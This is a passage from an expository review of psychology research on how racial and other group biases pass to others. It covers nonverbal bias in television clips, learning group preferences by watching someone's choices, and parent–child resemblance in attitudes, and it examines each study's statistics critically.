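Study 3a had 62 participants and used the same characters in both sets of clips, so viewers' feelings about particular actors could not explain the result. Study 3b had 35 participants and used sets matched for the characters' attractiveness, sociability, kindness and intelligence. In both studies, participants who watched the pro-White clips showed more pro-White bias on the test than those who watched the pro-Black clips. Neither study had a neutral comparison, so the pro-White clips may have increased the bias, the pro-Black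 clips may have reduced it, or both.

Study 4 added clips in which White and Black characters received equally warm treatment. It also replaced the IAT with affective priming, using faces flashed too briefly to be seen consciously. The 56 participants responded more positively to White faces after the pro-White clips than after the balanced ones, and more positively to Black faces after the pro-Black clips. Their responses to Asian faces, included as a check, did not change. Most of the effect therefore came from warmer associations with the favoured race. Compared with the balanced clips, the pro-White clips did not measurably worsen associations with Black faces.

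The questionnaire results were different again. Participants who had seen the pro-Black clips reported less prejudice against Black people than those who had seen the balanced clips, averaging 1.83 against 2.26. Those who had seen the pro-White clips averaged 2.22, almost the same as the balanced group. Weisbuch and colleagues suggest that social norms against admitting prejudice could have kept the pro-White group's reports from rising. That is plausible, but the result shows only that favourable body language reduced openly reported prejudice. Weisbuch believes that watching enough biased television could nudge people towards explicit bias, according to Scientific American's report on the study. That may be true of years of viewing, but a single session of pro-White clips did not increase the prejudice participants reported.

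The larger worry is that many of the most important *p*-values are close to .05, the usual threshold for significance. The paper reports .05 for Study 3a, but the value works out at about .053, just above the threshold. Even if Study 3a measured the true effect exactly, a repeat with the same number of people would reach significance only about half the time. The results in Study 4 were somewhat stronger, and results on the different measures mostly indicate that the clips had some effect. The size of that effect is uncertain, and small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate it.

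The clips were also more consistent than ordinary television. Each set paired one race with warmth and the other with coldness, whereas the average gap between the races on the real shows was 0.20 on a seven-point scale. Viewers may see thousands of such scenes over the years, so a small bias could add up, or it could have little effect among everything else people see and hear about race. The experiments measured attitudes soon after the clips and did not test which happens.

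### Whether viewers could see the pattern

Weisbuch and colleagues tested whether people could tell which race the clips favoured. They told 22 White viewers that the clips from Study 3b contained a hidden pattern, showed half of them the pro-White set and half the pro-Black set, and then asked which race had received better treatment. In each group, five of the 11 viewers (45 per cent) said Black characters. Overall, half the viewers were right, the rate expected from guessing.

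The researchers concluded that the influence was unconscious. They accept that viewers could recognise a smile or a frown in any one clip, but viewers apparently could not combine what they saw across clips and report that one race had been treated better. The test should have made this easier, because the viewers knew there was something to find.

But 22 people are too few to show that viewers cannot see the pattern. At least 17 of them would have had to answer correctly for the result to differ significantly from chance. Even if viewers could identify the favoured race two times out of three, a test of this size would miss that ability about four times in five. A researcher would need about 70 viewers to have a good chance of detecting it.

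The 22 viewers were also not the people whose attitudes the experiments measured. A stronger test would ask each participant about the pattern after measuring their attitude, then check whether the clips had also influenced those who could not identify the pattern. People can be unable to describe a pattern they have partly noticed, so a test that asked how confident they were might detect more awareness.

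The preschool and television experiments suggest different answers about whether noticing a bias makes people more or less likely to adopt it. Skinner and colleagues found slightly weaker effects when they included children who had not identified the adults' preference, which suggests that noticing strengthened the effect, although those children may just have paid less attention. Weisbuch and colleagues argue that noticing a bias can protect people from it. An adult who hears a racist remark can reject it, but has less reason to resist a long series of slightly cold expressions. Both could be right, because a four-year-old may take an adult's obvious preference as useful information, while an adult may recognise the same behaviour as prejudice. To settle this, researchers would have to show everyone the same biased scenes and point out the bias to only some of them.

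### An association or a social norm

Viewers of such clips might learn an association through evaluative conditioning that makes Black people seem less pleasant. Or they might learn a social norm, a belief about how people usually behave or what they value. Someone who has learned only the norm may expect encounters between people of different races to be tense without disliking anyone. In Weisbuch and Pauker's later theory, people form this kind of expectation first and the attitude follows.

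In *Bias Contagion Across Racial Group Boundaries*, Meyers, Williams and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment in which the two accounts predict different behaviour. The 91 participants were Asian and Pacific Islander students, so they shared a racial group with neither the White characters showing the bias nor the Black characters receiving it. Everyone watched 27 silent clips of White characters being friendly to other White characters. Half also watched 27 clips of White characters being cold to Black characters, while the other half watched 27 clips of White characters being warm to Black characters.

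Each participant then had a filmed interview with a Black or a White woman, in which they introduced themselves, discussed the legal drinking age and answered a question about reverse discrimination. Afterwards they took the personalised version of the IAT. Those who had seen the cold clips showed more pro-White bias, with an average *D* score of 0.28 against 0.12 (*p* = .031). The influence therefore does not seem to depend on belonging to the same racial group as the people who show the bias. The personalised labels make it less likely that the scores reflect only knowledge of other people's attitudes, though they cannot rule this out.

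If the cold clips had only taught participants to associate Black people with something bad, participants should have been less friendly to Black interviewers whatever the topic. If the clips had taught them that encounters across racial lines go badly, they should have been less friendly to both Black and White interviewers, especially when talking about race. Judges watched silent clips showing only the participants and rated their friendliness from −4 to 4. On the question about race, participants who had seen the cold clips averaged 0.99 and the others 1.43. The two groups did not differ reliably in the introductions or the answers about drinking. The pattern was similar for Black and White interviewers, which fits the second explanation.

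This is suggestive, but the difference on the race question narrowly missed significance (*p* = .056), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they smiled during any part of the interview. The samples were again small, with fewer than 25 people for each combination of clips and interviewer, so a real difference between Black and White interviewers could easily have gone undetected.

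When Meyers and colleagues controlled for IAT scores, the clips no longer had a significant effect on friendliness, as the association account would predict. But participants with more pro-White scores were clearly less friendly only when answering a White interviewer's question about race, which that account does not predict. The researchers propose that viewers learn both associations, which change their attitudes, and norms, which change their behaviour. They describe this as speculative because they did not measure what participants believed about encounters between races. Alternatively, students might have felt uncomfortable discussing race because they had just watched White people behave coldly towards Black people, without having learned any norm.

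In research on gender, Lamer and colleagues asked about norms directly. They first analysed 432 clips from 12 American children's shows. From each show they chose a typically feminine girl, a typically masculine boy, and a girl and a boy who did not fit these stereotypes. Other characters treated those who fitted the stereotypes slightly more positively, with an average score of 4.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.79 for those who did not. The difference explained less than 2 per cent of the variation between clips. Both groups behaved about equally positively themselves, so their own friendliness probably did not explain the difference in treatment.

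The researchers then showed 24 silent clips to 68 girls of primary-school age. In the clips shown to half the girls, characters responded warmly to children who fitted the stereotypes and coldly to those who did not. The other half saw the reverse. Girls who saw the traditional pattern felt more pressure to be feminine, but only if they were good at reading emotions from nonverbal signals. A second experiment with 91 children had the same result. The signals may have been too subtle for some children to read. Small samples estimate differences between subgroups poorly, and the finding depends on such a difference, so the replication is valuable, particularly because the researchers registered its design and analyses in advance.

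According to Meyers and colleagues, the children in these experiments changed their beliefs about what other people valued, but not their own attitudes about gender. A girl who concludes that everyone dislikes tomboys may not dislike them herself, but she may still stop climbing trees or stay silent when others mock a tomboy. Other children may then take her behaviour as further evidence of the norm. A bias could spread this way through people who do not hold it themselves.

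Adults may learn the norm and the attitude together. Weisbuch and Ambady (2009), in *Unspoken Cultural Influence*, found that characters on popular television shows behaved especially warmly towards slim women. Women who watched clips with this pattern came to see slimness as more important to both their culture's ideal of beauty and their own, and their attitudes towards slim women became more positive. The difference from Lamer and colleagues' results could be due to the viewers' age, the topic or chance.

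Most of this evidence comes from overlapping teams. Weisbuch and Pauker co-wrote the 2009 race study and the later papers led by Meyers and Lamer, so the later results support the original finding but are not independent replications of it. *How Culturally Prevalent Patterns of Nonverbal Behavior Can Influence Discrimination Against Women Leaders* (2025) extends the method to the workplace with larger samples. Across 18 popular shows, interactions between leaders and their subordinates were more negative when the leader was a woman. In two experiments, with 193 and 237 participants, people who had watched clips favouring male leaders were more likely than those who had watched clips favouring female leaders to choose to work for a White man rather than a White woman.

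This result is easier to relate to discrimination because it measures a choice rather than a reaction time. However, it does not show what the participants learned. Some may have come to think less of women as leaders, while others may only have expected an office run by a woman to be unpleasant because the staff would resent her.

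## Group preferences learned by watching someone's choices

People also reveal their attitudes by whom they choose. Suppose a new member of a football club notices that the captain usually picks players from one of two local schools. He may conclude that this school produces better players, when the captain just prefers its pupils' company. This can happen without anyone smiling, scowling or saying a word about either school. He can also watch how the chosen players perform, which should correct his mistake if the schools are equally good.

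In *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* (2024), the psychologists David Schultner, Björn Lindström, Mina Cikara and David Amodio tested whether people learn group preferences by watching someone else's choices. Across six experiments, 1,550 adults watched someone choose partners from two groups and saw how the partners responded. The two groups were equally generous on average, but observers came to prefer whichever group the person they watched preferred.

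### Where the demonstrators' bias came from

The demonstrators were earlier participants whose choices the researchers had recorded. Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, explain how the demonstrators became biased. Before playing a money-sharing game, the demonstrators read about the two groups they would play with. One came from a wealthy society with little crime and had a reputation for honesty and generosity. The other came from a poor society with a lot of serious crime and had a reputation for hostility and dishonesty. The descriptions drew on American stereotypes of White and Black people but did not mention race. Each player appeared as an avatar whose hair and clothing colours showed their group.

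Each group had four players, who shared a point 70, 60, 40 or 30 per cent of the time. In each of 160 training rounds, participants saw one player from each group, picked one within two seconds and found out whether that player shared. They then made 96 choices without feedback, covering every pairing across the groups. Points were worth money, so participants could earn more by ignoring the groups and remembering which individuals shared most.

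Participants did learn who shared most, but they also favoured the group with the good reputation. Schultner and colleagues compared several mathematical models of how this might happen. In the best-fitting model, participants expected less of the group with the bad reputation from the start, and they did not raise their expectations enough when its members shared. A model in which participants started with a bias but learned equally well about both groups fitted less well, and one in which they applied the stereotype and learned nothing from the game fitted worst.

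Warnings did not remove the bias. In one experiment, 154 participants had to pass a quiz on the instruction to judge players individually and disregard the stereotypes, but they still favoured the group with the good reputation. Time to think may have helped more. In another experiment, 87 participants also decided, with no time limit, how much of their winnings to entrust to each player. They gave more to players who had shared more, and the stereotypes had no significant effect on the amounts. The estimated effect still slightly favoured the group with the good reputation, so a small bias may have remained.

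### What the observers learned

In Study 1 of the observer experiments, 290 students each watched one demonstrator's training rounds, including whether each chosen player shared. The students knew that the players came from two groups but had not read the group descriptions. They then chose among the same players, with a cash bonus for picking those who would share. Like the demonstrators, they favoured the more generous individuals and the group with the good reputation.

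Observers with more biased demonstrators tended to be more biased themselves. The correlation was 0.29, so differences between demonstrators accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in observers' bias. The average bias was small, with observers choosing the favoured group about 53 per cent of the time in both Study 1 and Study 2, which repeated the procedure with 114 online workers.

Many of the demonstrators had shown no bias, or had favoured the other group, so observers often had little to pick up. Study 3 therefore used only demonstrators whose bias was above the median. These demonstrators favoured the group with the good reputation 63 per cent of the time on average, and their 140 observers did so 61 per cent of the time.

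Observers in Study 1 also misjudged how often the players had shared. Their estimates were about 3.5 percentage points higher for the favoured group, although the groups had shared equally often. The error was larger among observers whose demonstrators had been more biased. Observers also estimated how often the demonstrator had chosen each player. They correctly reported that generous players were chosen more often, but their estimates did not reflect the demonstrator's group preference.

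The researchers call this misattribution. The observers treated evidence of a demonstrator's preference as evidence of a group's generosity. People who make this mistake have little reason to correct it, because their preference seems to come from their own observation of the group's behavior.

### How a choice can change an estimate

The researchers explain the mistake by value shaping, which means raising one's own estimate of an option because someone else chose it. Their learning rule combines this with ordinary learning from outcomes:

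*Q* ← *Q* + α(*R* − *Q*) + κ(*A* − *Q*)

*Q* is the observer's estimate of how rewarding a group is, and the arrow means the result on the right replaces the old estimate. *R* is the outcome, 1 if the group's player shares and 0 if not. *A* is the demonstrator's action, 1 if the demonstrator chooses the group's player and 0 if the demonstrator passes that player over. The learning rates α and κ, both between 0 and 1, set how far the observer adjusts the estimate in response to outcomes and choices. Each bracket contains a prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the observer expected.

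Suppose α is 0.2, κ is 0.1, and the observer's estimate for the blue group starts at 0.5. The demonstrator picks a blue player, who does not share. The outcome lowers the estimate by 0.1, but the choice raises it by 0.05, which leaves 0.45. If the demonstrator had passed over the same player, and the observer had still seen that the player did not share, the estimate would have dropped to 0.35. The same behaviour therefore lowers the estimate less when the demonstrator chose the player.

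Now suppose that both groups share half the time, and that the demonstrator picks blue players in 63 per cent of rounds and green players in 37 per cent. The observer sees both players' outcomes in every round. The estimates go up and down from round to round, but they settle around the point where the pull from outcomes and the pull from choices balance:

*Q* = (α × sharing rate + κ × choice rate) ÷ (α + κ)

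This is (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.63) ÷ 0.3, or about 0.54, for the blue group and about 0.46 for the green group. More rounds would not remove the difference, because the demonstrator's choices keep producing it.

A softmax rule turns these estimates into choices:

Probability of choosing blue = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(*Q*<sub>blue</sub> − *Q*<sub>green</sub>)))

The inverse temperature β measures how consistently the observer picks the option with the higher estimate. At β = 0, the observer chooses at random. At β = 5, the observer picks blue about 61 per cent of the time, so a small difference in value nearly reproduces the demonstrator's bias. At β = 2, the observer would pick blue 54 per cent of the time. The example resembles Study 3, but this isn't evidence for the rule, because the learning rates and β are invented. Only the ratio of α to κ comes from the data. In Study 1, outcomes influenced observers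 about twice as much as the demonstrator's choices did.

### Is value shaping the right explanation?

Earlier experiments tested value shaping against two alternatives. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, had people choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, one of which gave a reward more often. Between their own choices, participants sometimes saw which symbol another player had picked, but never whether it was rewarded. In one alternative, decision biasing, seeing a choice influences the learner's next decision but doesn't change their estimates of the symbols' value. In the other, the learner works out what the other player values and takes this into account.

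Participants still followed the demonstrator after making further choices of their own. Value shaping predicts this because the demonstrator has changed the learner's estimate of the symbol's value, whereas a nudge should wear off quickly. Value shaping also fitted participants' choices best overall when the demonstrator was skilled, and again in data from a separate experiment with 302 people. Participants gave more weight to their own rewards than to the demonstrator's choices. When the demonstrator picked the worse symbol 80 per cent of the time, a model without imitation fitted best.

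In the sharing game, a model that used both outcomes and demonstrators' choices explained observers' behaviour better than a model that used either one alone. This shows that the choices mattered, but not that value shaping was the reason. Decision biasing is an unlikely explanation, because observers made all their own choices after the demonstrations had ended. But the researchers did not fit a model in which observers work out what the demonstrator values, so the comparison cannot rule out that explanation. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making*, a 2023 review, calls for more research on the relative importance of value shaping and decision biasing.

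Value shaping may also explain behaviour best when everyone wants the same thing. In *Flexible integration of social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues had groups of four search grids for high payoffs. Each person had a different grid, but a good area on one was usually good on the others. Value shaping predicted participants' behaviour less well than a model in which people treat others' results as less reliable evidence about their own grid. When the researchers simulated learners who all had the same payoffs, the two models performed about equally well.

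The sharing game is closer to the second case, because a generous player was equally useful to the demonstrator and the observer. Outside the lab, someone may choose a friend or an employee for reasons that do not apply to the person watching. If people discount choices made for such reasons, they may pick up less of the demonstrator's bias than they did in the game.

### Whether observers assume the demonstrator knows something

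Observers might have learned the preference because they saw less of one group and so missed evidence of its generosity. In Study 4, with 339 participants, half the observers saw only the chosen player's outcome, and the other half saw what both players would have done. The bias was just as strong among those who saw both outcomes. However, only one of the two players shared in each round of the original game, and the demonstrators knew this. An observer who realised it could have worked out the missing outcome, so the extra information may have added little.

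Observers might also have assumed that the demonstrator had a good reason for each choice. In the football club, the new member may suppose that the captain has seen the players train. In Study 5, some of the 364 observers were told that a computer had made the choices at random. If this assumption contributed to the bias, these observers should have shown less of it. Their estimated bias was slightly larger, although the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .067).

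Some participants may not have believed that the choices were random. The "computer" was replaying the choices of biased human demonstrators, who had also learned to pick the more generous players, so observers who noticed that it often chose well had reason to doubt that it was choosing at random. In Harvard's *Looking at how prejudice is learned, passed* (2024), a news article about the research, Schultner suggests that people may have thought of the computer as human or as a robot with a purpose. The researchers also suggest a simpler explanation, that people pay more attention to whatever is chosen and come to value it more as a result.

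Simulations show that a learner can in principle take on someone else's values without considering what that person knows or wants. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, created artificial learners that searched a small maze for rewards alongside an expert. Some used value shaping, which means they raised their estimate of a move's value when they saw the expert make it. By the end, their estimates were closer to the expert's than those of learners who had explored alone. When the researchers removed the expert and swapped two of the rewards, the value-shaping learners did worse at first, because some of the values they had picked up were now misleading. The simulations cannot show whether people learn this way.

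Study 6 suggests that beliefs about the demonstrator do matter. The researchers told 303 observers that their demonstrator had scored either above or below average on a reasoning test. The correlation between demonstrators' and observers' group preferences was 0.51 when observers thought the demonstrator competent and 0.30 when they did not. Observers followed a competent demonstrator more closely whichever group the demonstrator favoured. The average bias was the same in both conditions because demonstrators differed in which group they favoured and how strongly. But observers still followed an incompetent demonstrator about as closely as the students in Study 1, who knew nothing about their demonstrators, had followed theirs.

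Najar and colleagues analysed data from 302 people and found that participants imitated a better player more than a worse one only if they could see the players' scores on an intelligence test. According to *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, people also prefer to watch high-performing partners, and those with this preference rely more on imitation.

People may follow competent people more closely out of a habit that has been rewarded before, without thinking about what those people know. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025), participants first played a game in which most other players chose either the better or the worse option. When participants then faced two new options, 92 per cent of those who had seen the majority choose correctly followed it on their first choice,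 compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen it choose wrongly.

Some evidence also suggests that people track others' preferences without being asked. Le Denmat, Schultner and Lindström (2026), in *Spontaneous Tracking of Others' Minds In Social Learning*, tested 320 people on a task in which a demonstrator's preferences did not affect participants' rewards. Participants' behaviour suggested that they tracked these preferences anyway, although the modelling indicated that people varied in this. Some observers in the sharing game may therefore have thought about why the demonstrator chose a player, while others may just have come to value the players they saw chosen.

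### Noticing the preference did not prevent the mistake

The researchers call the transmission implicit because observers in Study 1 did not notice the demonstrators' group preference. But those demonstrators favoured one group only about 54 per cent of the time on average, a bias that would be hard to spot even for someone looking for it. Study 3 used more biased demonstrators, but the researchers did not ask observers whether they had noticed the preference.

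In Study 5, which also used highly biased demonstrators, the researchers did ask observers about the demonstrator's preference, and this time observers noticed that the demonstrator preferred one group. They still wrongly believed that this group had shared more, and they chose its members more often. This false belief predicted their choices better than their view of the demonstrator's preference did. Observers can therefore notice the preference without realising how it has affected them. Telling them that a demonstrator has a favourite may not protect them unless they also understand that the favoured group did not share more.

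However, the false belief may not have caused the observers' choices. Someone who has come to like a group for any reason may both choose its members and overestimate how often they shared. The experiments on direct learning also suggest that such beliefs are only part of the explanation. In the experiment with 87 participants, the effect of the stereotypes on choices fell by more than half but did not disappear when Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues adjusted for how generous each participant thought the players had been.

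With real racial groups, people's choices can even favour one group while their stated beliefs favour the other. In *How Does Race Affect the Formation of Social Preferences in Direct Interactions?* (Traast, Doosje and Amodio, 2023), White Americans played a similar game with White and Black players who shared equally often. Their choices showed they had learned to expect less from Black players, but their reports of who had shared were relatively favourable to Black players. They may have adjusted their reports to avoid seeming prejudiced, or their choices may have reflected something they could not report. These participants learned from their own interactions, so the result does not show what observers would do.

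### From eight avatars to a prejudice

A preference for certain players becomes a prejudice only if it extends to their group. To test this, the researchers compared a model in which each choice changed the observer's estimate of one player with a model in which it changed the estimate of the whole group. The group model did better in Study 1, but only modestly, with 57 per cent of the statistical support to the individual model's 43 per cent. Observers also chose only among the eight players they had already watched, whereas the preschool experiments on body language introduced new group members. It is therefore unclear whether observers would have been biased against a group member they had not watched.

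The experiments also left out most of what happens when people meet. The players were avatars who only shared or withheld a point, and observers had no earlier experience of either group. This setup made it possible to show that the demonstrator's choices had created the preference, but it may also have made those choices unusually influential. In the Harvard article, Cikara urges caution about applying the results outside the laboratory. She also notes that observers paid close attention to individual players' records and did not copy the demonstrator regardless of what they stood to lose.

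All the observers were adults, and those in Studies 2 to 6 were online workers. The researchers recruited 1,838 people but analysed data from only 1,550, mainly because they excluded those who failed too many attention checks. The results therefore apply to people who were paying attention, and casual onlookers might learn less. Children might learn more, since they know less about most groups and rely more on adults, but the experiments did not include them. The observers also did not face the slower decisions about trust in which the first generation showed no clear bias.

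The researchers suggest that observers could influence others through their own choices, but their experiments stopped at the second generation. How far a bias could spread depends on how much of it each observer picks up. The companion paper includes two further experiments with observers. In one, the demonstrators had been told to ignore the stereotypes. In both, the observers' bias was only about two-fifths as strong as the demonstrators'. If every later generation lost the same proportion, little bias would remain after a few steps, unless people kept hearing the stereotypes from elsewhere. But in Study 3, observers were almost as biased as their demonstrators, and only experiments with longer chains can show which pattern is more typical.

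## How much parents and children resemble each other, and why

Observers in the sharing game watched a stranger for one session, whereas children watch their parents for years. If people learn many attitudes by watching others, parents and children should have similar attitudes. On average they do, but only loosely, and learning from parents may not explain all of the resemblance.

The broadest evidence comes from *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?* (Degner and Dalege, 2013), which combined 131 studies of parents' and children's attitudes to other groups, covering more than 45,000 parent–child pairs over 60 years. Degner and Dalege call the average correlation medium-sized, and *The influence of cooperation and competition on preschoolers' prosociality*, a later study of how children share, reports it as *r* = 0.38. Parents and children seem to resemble each other about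 as much in their political attitudes. Meeusen and Boonen, in *Facilitators of intergenerational similarity*, note that adolescents resemble their parents less than early theorists expected.

### What the correlation means for one child

With a correlation of 0.38, parents' attitudes account for about 14 per cent of the variation in children's. Suppose that attitudes follow a bell curve and that a mother is more prejudiced than 84 per cent of mothers. About two-thirds of children with such mothers would be more prejudiced than the average child. Knowing a mother's attitude would reduce the errors in guessing her child's by only 7 or 8 per cent.

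The correlation can also understate what children learn at home, because it measures only whether more prejudiced parents have more prejudiced children. In a town where every parent disliked a neighbouring people equally, every child might learn the dislike from a parent, yet there would be no correlation because the parents did not differ.

The correlation between parents' and children's attitudes depended on whether parents or children reported the parents' attitudes, how private the assessment was, and how closely the measures used for parents and children matched. Pirchio, Passiatore and colleagues (2018), in *A Chip Off the Old Block*, warn that asking children about their parents can inflate the correlation. A child who is unsure what her father thinks may assume that he agrees with her.

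The correlation was also weaker at early ages. According to *Old Age-Related Stereotypes of Preschool Children*, Degner and Dalege attribute this partly to differences in measurement. A parent can fill in a questionnaire, for example, while a four-year-old may have to choose between photographs. Their results therefore do not show that parents become more influential as children grow up. The correlation was similar for mothers and fathers, and for sons and daughters.

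Young children may not yet have a single attitude that could match a parent's. In *Children's Use of Race in Their Social Judgments*, Muñoz, Enright and colleagues (2025) tested 666 Asian, Black, Latine and White children aged four to six in five parts of the United States. The children rated how much they liked other children in photographs, gave erasers to one child in each pair, chose how far away to sit from a child, and picked which of two adults was "in charge". On average, they slightly favoured their own racial group on the first three tasks (*d* = 0.12, 0.09 and 0.10), but not when judging who was in charge.

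A child who favoured their own group on one of the first three tasks was no more likely to do so on another (correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.03), so a parent's attitude could hardly predict all three well. Muñoz and colleagues did not report the parents' racial attitudes, but they compared the children's answers with the parents' politics. Children of more conservative parents showed a slightly stronger preference for their own group on the liking task (*r* = 0.10), but the correlation was below the researchers' threshold for interpretation. Parents' politics had almost no relationship with children's answers on the other tasks.

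### Children who feel close to their parents

Allport expected children to take on a parent's prejudice more readily if they identified with that parent. Sinclair, Dunn and Lowery tested this in *The relationship between parental racial attitudes and children's implicit prejudice* (2005) with fourth and fifth graders (about nine to eleven years old). The children completed implicit and explicit measures of prejudice against Black people and a survey about how strongly they identified with their parents. The parents answered questions about their own racial attitudes. Parents' and children's prejudice corresponded more closely when the children identified strongly with their parents.

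Shared genes alone do not easily explain this, because a child inherits half of each parent's genes whether or not they get on. But the study did not vary how close the families were. Children who already agree with their parents may feel closer to them, and close families may spend more time together and talk more.

A child who wants to be like a parent must also work out what the parent thinks. *The role of child perception and motivation in political socialization* (2021) found that closeness made children want to share their parents' political values but did not help them recognise those values. Racial attitudes may be particularly hard to recognise. In *Relations between colorblind socialization and children's racial bias* (2012), 84 White American mothers read two books about race to their four- and five-year-olds. Nearly all avoided talking about race or treated it as unimportant,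 and neither the mothers nor the children could accurately predict the other's racial attitudes. Muñoz and colleagues cite another finding from this research, that White children in mostly White schools showed less bias if their mothers had more friends from racial minorities. The children could see whom their mothers spent time with, even if nobody discussed it.

Communication also mattered in a study of how people read ambiguous emotions. Dolan (2025), in *Emotional bias may run in families*, describes how Ashley Humphries and colleagues showed surprised faces, which can suggest good news or bad, to 136 parents and their children, aged 6 to 17. Children tended to see the faces as negative if their parents did, even though parent and child did the task separately. The resemblance was stronger in families where the child reported good communication, and disappeared where communication was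 poor. Trust between parent and child made no significant difference.

The researchers also paired children at random with other parents in the study, and the real pairs were more alike. The resemblance is therefore unlikely to have come only from living in the same part of the country. It could still be partly genetic, since all the parents were biological parents.

### Mothers' implicit attitudes

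Parents' stated attitudes may be a poor guide to those of younger children. Castelli, Zogmaister and Tomelleri (2009), in *The Transmission of Racial Attitudes Within the Family*, measured White parents' implicit and explicit racial attitudes and the racial attitudes of their three- to six-year-olds. Parents' explicit attitudes were unrelated to their children's. Mothers' implicit attitudes predicted the children's attitudes, but fathers' did not.

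This fits the earlier Italian experiment, in which children seemed to ignore an adult's friendly words and respond to his cold manner. A mother might say that she likes everyone but tense up when a Black stranger sits beside her. But the family study did not record how mothers behaved, so it cannot show that their body language passed on the attitude. The contrast with fathers is also uncertain, because a significant result for one parent and a non-significant one for the other do not prove that the two differ. Degner and Dalege found no such difference across their studies.

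Pirchio and colleagues tried to extend the finding with 318 Italian children aged three to nine, using a child's version of the Implicit Association Test. The mothers filled in a questionnaire about immigrants that included both blatantly prejudiced statements (such as that immigrants take Italians' jobs) and subtler ones (such as that immigrants teach their children values not needed in Italy). Mothers' subtle prejudice correlated with children's implicit scores (*r* = 0.18, *p* = .033), but their blatant prejudice did not (*r* = 0.06). Neither kind was related to the preferences children expressed openly.

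The correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in children's scores, and it comes from only 145 of the 318 families. The difference between 0.18 and 0.06 could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The mothers reported their subtle prejudice on a questionnaire, so the study does not confirm that a mother's implicit score predicts her child's. ASU News' *ASU study* (2023) describes more direct evidence from the United States, where parents' implicit racial bias predicted young White children's generosity.

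### Four other reasons for resemblance

A child may resemble a parent without having learned anything from the parent's expressions or choices. Parents pass on genes that might make both parent and child wary of anything unfamiliar. The two also usually live in the same neighbourhood and watch some of the same television. Scott (2024) recalls that the developmental psychologist Phyllis Katz compared a growing child to a twig bent by many forces, including parents, teachers, peers, the media and the wider culture.

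Children also hear remarks that parents do not intend as lessons. *Who's to blame?*, a study of 249 mothers and their six- to ten-year-olds in the Netherlands, looks for subtle negative messages about other groups in everyday conversations about why people behave as they do. If a mother blames a shove on the boy's character when he is from one group, but on a crowded corridor when he is from another, she conveys an attitude without stating it.

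Children also influence their parents. A girl who makes friends with a classmate from another ethnic group may bring the two families together, and her parents' attitudes may change after hers do. A single survey cannot distinguish this from a child learning from her parents.

### Separating genes from upbringing

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, any extra similarity between identical twins must be genetic. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of variation in a population that comes from genetic differences, is:

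heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If attitudes correlate at 0.60 in identical twins and 0.40 in fraternal twins, heritability is 0.40. The remaining 0.20 of the identical twins' correlation comes from the environment they share. *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* cites studies that put the heritability of attitudes on several political issues at about 50 per cent. But because the calculation compares only twins, it cannot show whether the effect of the shared environment comes from parents, school or the neighbourhood.

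Adoption studies do include the parents. Adopted children share a home with their adoptive parents but are no more related to them than to strangers, so a resemblance suggests an influence of upbringing, unless agencies matched children to similar families. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. They found both genetic and nongenetic transmission from both parents for most of the seven political attitudes they measured. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the effects of the parental environment were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism, according to results quoted in *Your political views are not your own* (2021), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the study.

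The parents' influence therefore lasted long after most of the children would have left home. But adoptive families also share a neighbourhood, so the nongenetic part of the resemblance may come from more than what parents said and did.

Studies of political behaviour agree less well. *It Runs in the Family* studied Swedish adoptees and found that factors before and after birth contributed equally to the link between parents and children in running for office. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* studied adolescents and young adults and found that the parental environment had virtually no effect. The two studies covered different ages and activities, and running for office is much rarer than taking part in politics.

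### What the children of twins show about anxiety

A third design compares children with their parent's twin. A child is as closely related genetically to the mother's identical twin as to the mother, but usually lives with the mother and not the aunt. If genes alone explain the resemblance in anxiety, the child should be as much like the aunt as like the mother. If the mother's anxiety makes the child anxious, the child should be more like the mother than the aunt.

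The following invented example assumes that anxiety correlates at 0.40 between identical twins, 0.20 between fraternal twins, and 0.20 between parent and child:

| Child's correlation with | If genes alone explain it | If the parent's anxiety alone explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The parent | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The parent's identical twin | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| The parent's fraternal twin | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The right-hand figures are nonzero because the aunt resembles the mother, who influences the child. Each figure is the parent–child correlation multiplied by the correlation between the twins.

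*The Intergenerational Transmission of Anxiety* (Eley, McAdams and colleagues, 2015) applied this design to 385 Swedish families of identical twins and 486 of fraternal twins. The researchers measured anxiety and neuroticism (a general tendency towards worry and low mood) in the twins and their adolescent children. PsychiatryOnline reports that the resemblance between parents and children appeared to be environmental rather than genetic.

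This seems to conflict with twin studies, which put the heritability of anxiety at 30 to 50 per cent, according to Nimphy and colleagues. Both findings can be true if the genes that make some adolescents more anxious than others are largely different from the genes that do so in middle age. The study may also have missed a small genetic effect, because aunts and uncles resemble children only weakly under either explanation.

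In *Sex-Specific Transmission of Anxiety Disorders From Parents to Offspring*, Pavlova, Bagnell and colleagues (2022) studied 398 Canadian children and young people. Those with an anxious parent of their own sex were more likely to have an anxiety disorder than those with an anxious parent of the other sex. Children inherit about half their genes from each parent, so this difference suggests that they may model themselves on the parent of the same sex.

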